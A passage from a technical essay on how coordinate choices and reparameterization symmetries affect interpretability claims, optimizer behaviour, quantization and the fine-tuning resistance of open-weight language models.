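The output is still x. As before, the first coordinate has no effect, the second is dormant, and the third passes the input on. But the new third axis is the old diagonal direction, and the old third axis is now (−0.82, 0.58, 0), a mixture of the coordinate without effect and the dormant one. Patching along either direction works in both versions, so the effect of the patch is covariant, whereas the label "illusory" depends on the choice of coordinates.

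Makelov and colleagues argue that this escape isn't available in real models, because the rotation would have to mix the activations of different components. They tested GPT-2 small on sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They patched in the opposite order of the names and measured how far the right name's lead over the wrong one fell. A fall of more than 100% means that the wrong name now scored higher on average.

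| What they patched | Fall in preference |
|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% |
| A direction found in that layer's neurons | 46.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the layer's output matrix ignores | 13.5% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| That direction, without the part that later matrices ignore | 127.5% |

In the MLP layer, most of the direction's effect came from combining a part that the output matrix ignores with a part that is nearly dormant. Splitting the direction this way requires an inner product, but GPT-2's neurons use GELU, so their only symmetry is reordering, which preserves angles. The evidence that this direction is not part of the model's normal computation is therefore stronger than in the toy network. The direction can still be useful for control. Méloux and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' reply that such an explanation meets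 the practical goals of predicting and manipulating behaviour.

### Many circuits in one network

Even with fixed coordinates, a network can contain many circuits that compute the same function. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons on XOR and enumerated every subgraph. Of these, 85 computed XOR perfectly on their own. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate whose values match its activations, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

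They also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for neurons that implement it. They tested candidate neurons with interchange interventions, in which they swapped the neurons' activations between two inputs, swapped the algorithm's variable in the same way, and checked whether the outputs agreed. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 placements in the network that passed this test perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

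Larger networks made the problem worse. Increasing the width of the hidden layers from two to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

Part of this ambiguity comes from the criterion for a circuit. A subgraph counts if it gives the right answers for XOR's four input combinations after everything else is deleted, even if the full network doesn't rely on it. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving a component out. They doubt that preferring the smallest circuit would be enough, because a circuit with one extra node isn't obviously wrong.

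### Unrestricted maps

In a large network, a variable may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore first apply an invertible map to the activations, swap some of the new coordinates, and map the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. They assume that:

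- there are countably many possible inputs
- different inputs give different activations in every layer
- every output is reachable from every layer
- the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.

Since each activation identifies its input, the map itself can compute the algorithm's variable and store it in a separate coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map can look up the answer the algorithm would give and return an activation that produces it. The network only has to map different inputs to different activations and be able to produce every output.

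The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data, but researchers often did in experiments. With a flexible nonlinear map, randomly initialized Pythia language models matched an algorithm for the "Mary and John" task with 100% accuracy on held-out interventions. A fully trained model with 31 million weights, which can't do the task, also matched the algorithm, though less accurately. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in a fully trained model that had learned the task.

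Restricting the maps therefore makes the claim informative again. A linear map can't act as a lookup table, so its success is evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues make this point, but add that the restriction assumes the network encodes information linearly. If it doesn't, a linear search will miss a variable that the network does encode, and they see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

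The architecture partly justifies restricting the maps to linear ones. Later layers read the normalized residual stream through linear maps, so this restriction is better justified there than a limit on the size of a nonlinear map. But the experiments restricted the maps further, to rotations and reflections. That family is stable only if the allowed changes of basis are also rotations and reflections. After a general invertible map, the matching alignment would also be a general invertible map, which this search doesn't include.

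### The Interaction Basis

Instead of restricting which maps count, we could look for a basis that is the same whatever coordinates we start from. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, construct one from two matrices for each layer. G averages the products of pairs of activations over the data. M does the same for the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the activations. The construction has three steps:

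1. Rotate and rescale the activations so that G becomes the identity, dropping directions in which they are always zero.
2. Rotate again so that M becomes diagonal, which doesn't disturb G.
3. Scale each direction by its effect on the output, dropping directions with no effect.

Step 1 is a form of whitening, so if two versions of the activations are related by an invertible linear map, they differ only by a rotation or reflection after this step. Step 2 finds the same axes in both versions, up to sign, unless M has repeated eigenvalues. With a single activation, the basis weights it by its mean square times the mean square of the derivative with respect to it, so rescaling the activation doesn't change the weight.

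In *The Local Interaction Basis*, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) compared a variant that uses derivatives with respect to the next layer with principal components, the directions of greatest variance. In small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, they could remove more interactions between layers without losing accuracy in the new basis than with principal components. This was true in every layer and with all five random seeds. One direction per layer separated animals from vehicles almost as well as the whole model did. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct group raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

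On modular addition, the new basis gave sparser interactions across the attention layer in all five models but across the MLP layer in only three. On GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked the position in the text, but most others had no clear meaning. Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the interactions in both the new basis and the principal component basis before the loss rose by 0.1, which they describe as a relatively large increase. They could remove slightly more in the new basis, but the results were noisy. They conclude that the method in its current form isn't applicable to large language models.

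One possible reason is that the basis has no more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can't separate features in superposition. The construction also treats activations and derivatives as independent when it approximates the Hessian. Removing the arbitrary choice of coordinates was therefore not enough to make the features interpretable.

### Comparing interpretations without writing them down

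In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) accept that one network has many circuits and that one circuit has many interpretations. They propose comparing interpretations by the sets of networks that implement them. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Changing the basis within a circuit then gives another member of the same set rather than a competing explanation.

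Nobody can list all the implementations, so their algorithm samples them. It changes components outside a network's circuit to produce a variant with the same interpretation. It then checks whether the original's representations are closer to the variant's or to those of a second network. Two sets of representations are close if a linear map can turn one into the other accurately. After repeating this in both directions, the algorithm gives a score of 1 if the variant and the second network are each closer half the time, and 0 if one of them is always closer.

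Sun and Toneva tested the algorithm on transformers they had built to detect whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. Four of the six designs sorted the list and two counted its entries. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting designs, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting designs. They also tested the algorithm on the "Mary and John" task, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in GPT-2 and Pythia. The average score was 0.13 between the two model families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

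The criterion still depends on which maps between networks and interpretations we allow. If we allow all of them, Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that every circuit implements every interpretation, so the comparison can't distinguish between circuits. The algorithm also has to be given the components that lie outside the circuit. For the language models, Sun and Toneva took these from the earlier circuit studies, so a mistake in those circuits could produce variants that don't share the original's interpretation.

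## When the coordinates themselves have effects

Claims about stored weights have a good defence against the counterexamples so far, because a trained network is a file of numbers as well as a function. Its developers drew the starting numbers from a particular distribution, an optimizer moved them, weight decay shrank them, random batches added noise and the hardware rounded the results. If these operations act differently on two sets of weights that compute the same function, then a weight norm or a special axis can help cause what training finds, and it is reasonable to measure it even though the function doesn't determine it. This is the best defence of coordinate-dependent claims, but the operations differ in how much they depend on the coordinates.

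### One step from two equal networks

The case is clearest for the optimizer. Take f(a, b) = ab with the loss ½(ab)², and start from (1, 1) and from (10, 0.1). The output is 1 at both points, but the gradient is (1, 1) at the first and (0.1, 10) at the second. With a learning rate η of 0.01, one step gives:

| Rule | From (1, 1) | Output | From (10, 0.1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (0.99, 0.99) | 0.9801 | (9.999, 0) | 0 |
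| Adam | (0.99, 0.99) | 0.9801 | (9.99, 0.09) | 0.8991 |
| What equality would require | (0.99, 0.99) | 0.9801 | (9.9, 0.099) | 0.9801 |

Kim shows that after one Adam step from (1, 1) and from (c, 1/c), the two networks' outputs differ by η(c + 1/c − 2). With c = 10 and η = 0.01, the difference is 0.081, and it grows without limit as c increases. Adam keeps the outputs closer together than gradient descent does because its first step ignores the size of the gradient. But for the two networks to stay equal when c = 10, the enlarged weight would have to move ten times as far as its original and the shrunken weight a tenth as far.

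In *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, Kim proves that no standard optimizer keeps two such copies of a transformer equal if both use the same learning rate. Multiplying a matrix by c divides its gradient by c, so an update rule Ψ would have to turn a gradient c times smaller into a step c times larger:

Ψ(g/c) = c · Ψ(g)

Gradient descent does the opposite. Lion, an optimizer that uses only signs, takes the same step in both cases, and so does Adam, apart from the effect of a small constant ε in its denominator. A rule whose steps stay bounded for small gradients can satisfy the equation only if it never moves the weights. Dividing both sides by c gives Ψ(g) = Ψ(g/c)/c. If the steps are bounded, the right-hand side goes to zero as c grows, so Ψ(g) must be zero.

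The proof assumes that the optimizer updates each matrix from that matrix's own gradients. A rule that also uses the partner matrix can keep the copies equal, for example by multiplying each gradient by the squared length of the partner's gradient. AdamW, the usual combination of Adam with weight decay, also keeps them equal if each weight has its own settings. When a weight is multiplied by s, its learning rate must also be multiplied by s, and its ε and weight decay must be divided by s.

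Kim also measured the effect in a 24-layer language model with 123.8 million weights. After 10,000 training steps, Kim reset the optimizer and trained several copies of the model for another 5,000 steps. In one copy, Kim had first rescaled the paired matrices by factors that grew with depth to about 100. This edit alone changed the validation loss by less than 0.0001, but after the further training the edited copy had a perplexity of 24.62, compared with 20.84 for the unedited one. Across seven seeds, the average increase was 3.78. When Kim repeatedly rescaled the matrices of each pair to equal norms during the further training, the edited copy finished with a perplexity of 20.85.

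This is strong causal evidence, because the copies differed only in how their weights represented the same function. It doesn't show that coordinates explain differences between unedited networks. In an unedited 101-million-weight model, the query and key norms stayed within about 16% of each other, and keeping them equal made no real difference to the final perplexity (22.91, against 22.88 without the correction). Ordinary training can produce larger imbalances. In Pythia 410M, the query and key norms drifted apart by a factor of up to 6 in deep layers, while in Pythia 1B they stayed within about 4%. Kim did not measure whether the drift in Pythia 410M affected its loss.

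### Carrying the metric along

Kristiadi and colleagues seem to prove the opposite. They study gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and show that it follows the same path in every coordinate system if the metric G is transformed too. The flow moves the weights with velocity −G⁻¹∇L. In new coordinates, the gradient becomes J⁻ᵀ∇L and the metric becomes J⁻ᵀGJ⁻¹, so the velocity is

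−(JG⁻¹Jᵀ)(J⁻ᵀ∇L) = −J(G⁻¹∇L)

which is the old velocity written in the new coordinates. This holds for every metric, including the Euclidean one.

The two results agree once we account for the metric. If we treat the move from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) as a relabelling and carry the Euclidean metric along, the metric becomes diag(0.01, 100) at the new point. Dividing the gradient (0.1, 10) by these entries and multiplying by η gives steps of 0.1 and 0.001, which match those required in the last row of the table. A standard optimizer instead uses the same Euclidean metric at both points. The path of training therefore depends on the function, the starting point and the metric. A file of weights doesn't record the metric.

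If the metric is carried along, a finite step gives exactly the same result in both coordinate systems when the relabelling is linear, as rescaling is. Otherwise the results agree only approximately. For example, a step of 0.01 down from a = 1 leads to 0.99, while the matching step in the coordinate ln a leads to e^(−0.01), or about 0.99005.

Kristiadi and colleagues add that every optimizer implies a metric. Gradient descent implies the Euclidean metric, and Adam implies one built from its running averages of squared gradients. This makes the defence more precise, because a claim about how curvature affects training should use the optimizer's own metric. When they measured curvature this way, Adam's minima were much sharper than those of stochastic gradient descent.

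### Which axes the optimizer uses

Gradient descent is sensitive to rescaling but not to rotation, because a rotation leaves the Euclidean metric unchanged. Adam is sensitive to both, and this is probably why the residual stream has special axes. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues measured how much the axes affect training speed. At each step, they rotated the gradient, let Adam compute its update in the rotated coordinates, and rotated the update back.

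Maes and colleagues found that a random rotation that mixed all the weights slowed Adam's training of a GPT-2 model by 16% and of a small vision transformer by 96%, but barely slowed that of a 50-layer residual network. Rotations that mixed only the weights leading into the same neuron did no significant harm in any of the three. When they derived the rotations from the gradients and updated them every 200 steps, GPT-2 trained faster than in its ordinary coordinates. The ordinary axes therefore help Adam train transformers, but they aren't the best ones.

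The axes can also affect what a network learns. *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025) studies a synthetic task in which one class of points forms two clusters, one above the other, and the second class forms a single cluster to their left. The best boundary between the classes is bent. A small ReLU network learned a bent boundary when trained with Adam and a straight one when trained with gradient descent. After the data was rotated by less than 6 degrees, training with Adam also gave a straight boundary, which was further from the best one than gradient descent's. Adam's apparent bias toward richer solutions therefore depended on how the data was aligned with the axes.

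Rotating the first-layer weights would have cancelled the rotation of the data exactly, so the network could represent the same boundaries before and after. DePavia and colleagues restored the bent boundary by running Adam along axes computed from the gradients, which rotate with the data. Their task has only two input dimensions, so there is no reason to expect such a clean reversal in a language model. The result does show that a preference attributed to an optimizer can depend on the coordinates as well.

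One response is to design optimizers whose behavior doesn't depend on arbitrary coordinates. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) proposes a general rule that transforming a layer by one of its symmetries should transform the update in the same way. This makes training more predictable but doesn't necessarily improve the results. In *Directions That Don't Drift*, Guerrero (2026) trained query and key matrices with one adaptive step size per head instead of one per entry, which makes the update consistent under rotations of the head's input. Accuracy on a small image benchmark was 6.79 percentage points higher than with AdamW. But when Guerrero varied the parts of the method separately, the whole gain came from how the method controls step size, not from its consistency under rotation.

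### Starting weights, decay and noise

Initialization sets a scale but usually doesn't single out any axes. If every entry of a matrix is drawn from the same Gaussian distribution, any rotation of the matrix is as likely as the matrix itself. Standard schemes give the query and key matrices the same variance, so each query-key pair starts out close to balanced when the two shapes match.

Weight decay is also unaffected by rotation but depends on scale. A decay step multiplies both matrices of a pair by the same factor, so on its own it doesn't change their ratio, as Kim points out. Under gradient flow, however, decay and the loss gradient together lead to balance. In the two-weight network, the loss gradient changes a² and b² at the same rate, so it leaves a² − b² constant. Decay at rate ω then multiplies this difference by e^(−2ωt), whatever the data are.

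Adam doesn't keep a² − b² constant, so this argument doesn't apply to it. Kim rescaled the pairs of a 296.7-million-weight model and trained it for 12,000 steps with AdamW. At the end, the norms of some query and key matrices still differed by a factor of about 1,800. So we can't assume that a network trained with weight decay has reached the balanced version of its function.

Noise from random batches adds no dependence on coordinates. The loss on each batch has the same symmetries as the full loss, so the noisy gradient transforms exactly as the full gradient does. Any dependence on coordinates therefore comes from how the optimizer uses that gradient. Noise that researchers add to the weights is different, since robustness to it depends on Euclidean flatness.

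### How the parameterization selects a function

When many functions fit the training data, the parameterization can determine which one training finds. The simplest example is linear regression with more weights than examples. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) write each weight as w = u² − v² and run gradient flow on u and v. Each weight can still take any value, so the family of functions is unchanged.

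Let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to w. The chain rule gives u a velocity of −2ug and v a velocity of 2vg, so the product uv never changes. If both start at α, then w starts at zero, uv stays at α², and w has the velocity

−4(u² + v²)g = −4√(w² + 4α⁴) · g

When α is large, all weights respond to their gradients at nearly the same rate, as they would if we trained w directly. When α is small, a weight responds very slowly near zero and faster as it grows, so a few weights can fit the data before the others have moved much.

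Suppose the data impose a single condition, w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. The formula that Woodworth and colleagues derive for the end point gives these solutions:

| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly on w, from zero | 0.400 | 0.800 | 1.200 |
| On u and v, α = 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 | 1.197 |
| On u and v, α = 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 | 1.048 |
| On u and v, α = 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 | 1.005 |

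All four solutions fit perfectly. In general, as α goes to zero, training approaches the solution with the smallest L1 norm, which tends to be sparse. As α grows, it approaches the solution with the smallest ordinary length. *High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Implicit Regularization* (2019) gives an informal explanation of the small-α case for a similar model, in which w is a product of two factors. Gradient descent from near zero tends to find factors with a small sum of squares, and the smallest such sum for a given w is 2|w|.

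The choice of coordinates can decide whether the model generalizes. If the true relation involves only r of d inputs, the solution with the smallest L1 norm needs on the order of r log d examples, while the one with the smallest L2 norm needs on the order of d. Of the arguments that coordinates matter, this one comes closest to what advocates of flatness and small norms wanted, because here the choice of coordinates improves predictions on new data.

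The parameterization has this effect only together with the starting point and the optimizer. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves a similar theorem for w = u² and stresses that it requires the limit of small starting weights. That limit can be hard to reach, since Woodworth and colleagues guarantee a nearly minimal L1 norm only for exponentially small α. Finite steps also change the result. According to *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026), gradient descent finds the minimum of a weighted L1 norm whose weights depend on the step size and the path of training. The deviation shrinks in proportion to the step size, but it can penalize non-zero coordinates more, so it doesn't directly promote sparsity.

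The sparse solution doesn't depend on u and v. The weights w multiply the inputs, so for fixed inputs the function determines them, and anyone can check their sparsity without knowing how training parameterized them. In this example, the coordinates help explain why training found the function but aren't needed to describe it. Similarly, in counting arguments, the training procedure can supply a measure over networks that the function alone doesn't determine.

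### The coordinates in a released file

Rounding gives developers a reason to change the coordinates after training. The change makes little difference in ordinary floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits for weights of any normal size. But compressed formats often round a whole group of weights to one evenly spaced grid. Suppose a grid with seven steps on each side of zero has to cover the weights 10 and 0.3, which lead into two different ReLU neurons. The spacing is 10/7 = 1.43, so 0.3 becomes 0 and the second neuron switches off. If we first divide the first neuron's incoming weight by 10 and multiply its outgoing weight by 10, the grid only has to cover 1 and 0.3. The spacing drops to 0.14, and 0.3 becomes 0.29.

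Rounding can therefore affect two copies of the same function very differently, as the defence requires. But compression tools exploit this by first rescaling the weights or, like *GaugeQuant*, rotating internal vectors, so a released model may come in coordinates that training never used. If someone has rotated the residual stream, a search for the special axes that Adam produced can fail. Rescaling the attention matrices makes their norms depend on the compression tool as well as on training.

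The file alone may not reveal that the matrices were rescaled after training. Ordinary training can also produce a large imbalance between paired matrices, as it did with the sixfold drift in Pythia 410M. In the released GPT-2 small, the value and output norms differ by a factor of up to 2.5. Giving each pair equal norms would put all rescaled copies into one standard form, but it would not recover the norms that training produced. To support a claim about how training produced a network, researchers therefore need the original checkpoint or a record of every later change.

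Predictions about further training, by contrast, depend on the coordinates in which that training starts, regardless of what happened before. The person who runs the training can choose those coordinates.

### Resistance to further fine-tuning

This affects the safety of models whose weights are public. Developers may filter dangerous material out of the training data, or train a harmful capability away afterwards, and hope that the model will be slow to learn it from further training. The speed depends on the weights, the optimizer and its settings. Two copies of the same function can learn at different speeds, just as they differed in Kim's resumed runs, so resistance to fine-tuning isn't a property of the function.

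Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that measures of information that stay the same under such rewritings can't by themselves certify that a released model will be slow to recover a removed capability. An invariant measure gives every equivalent copy the same score, so any guarantee based on it must also hold for the least resistant copy. The guarantee could still be useful if even that copy were slow to recover the capability, but to show this, developers would have to prove something about how training changes the model, not only about what information it contains at release.

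Invariance is useful in a flatness measure meant to describe the function, but it is a limitation when predicting resistance to fine-tuning, because that resistance varies between copies to which the measure assigns the same value. An evaluator who reports how long a model resisted fine-tuning should therefore state the optimizer, its settings and the version of the weights. If one model resists longer than another, the cause may be the data its developers removed or the coordinates in which they stored the weights.

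Removing dangerous information can still be useful. A model's capabilities without further training depend only on the function it computes, so removal can reduce them in every equivalent copy.

Models that behave identically can also diverge after ordinary fine-tuning, which behavioural tests beforehand would not reveal. Kim fine-tuned two copies of a GPT-2 model with 774 million weights, one with balanced query and key matrices and one with these matrices rescaled by a factor of 8. The copies behaved identically before fine-tuning. After 200 updates on the same data, their top predictions for the next token differed at 7.3% of positions in new text, compared with 0.65% for the balanced copy and the model as released. The differences need not be harmful. In a similar test on a smaller GPT-2, the edited copy predicted new text slightly better than the control.

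Balancing both copies before fine-tuning made the two runs identical, but balancing guarantees this only for copies that differ by rescaling. Adam is also sensitive to rotations within an attention head, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Passing a safety test before fine-tuning therefore can't replace testing the fine-tuned model, even when the fine-tuning data are harmless and another copy of the same function has passed after the same training.
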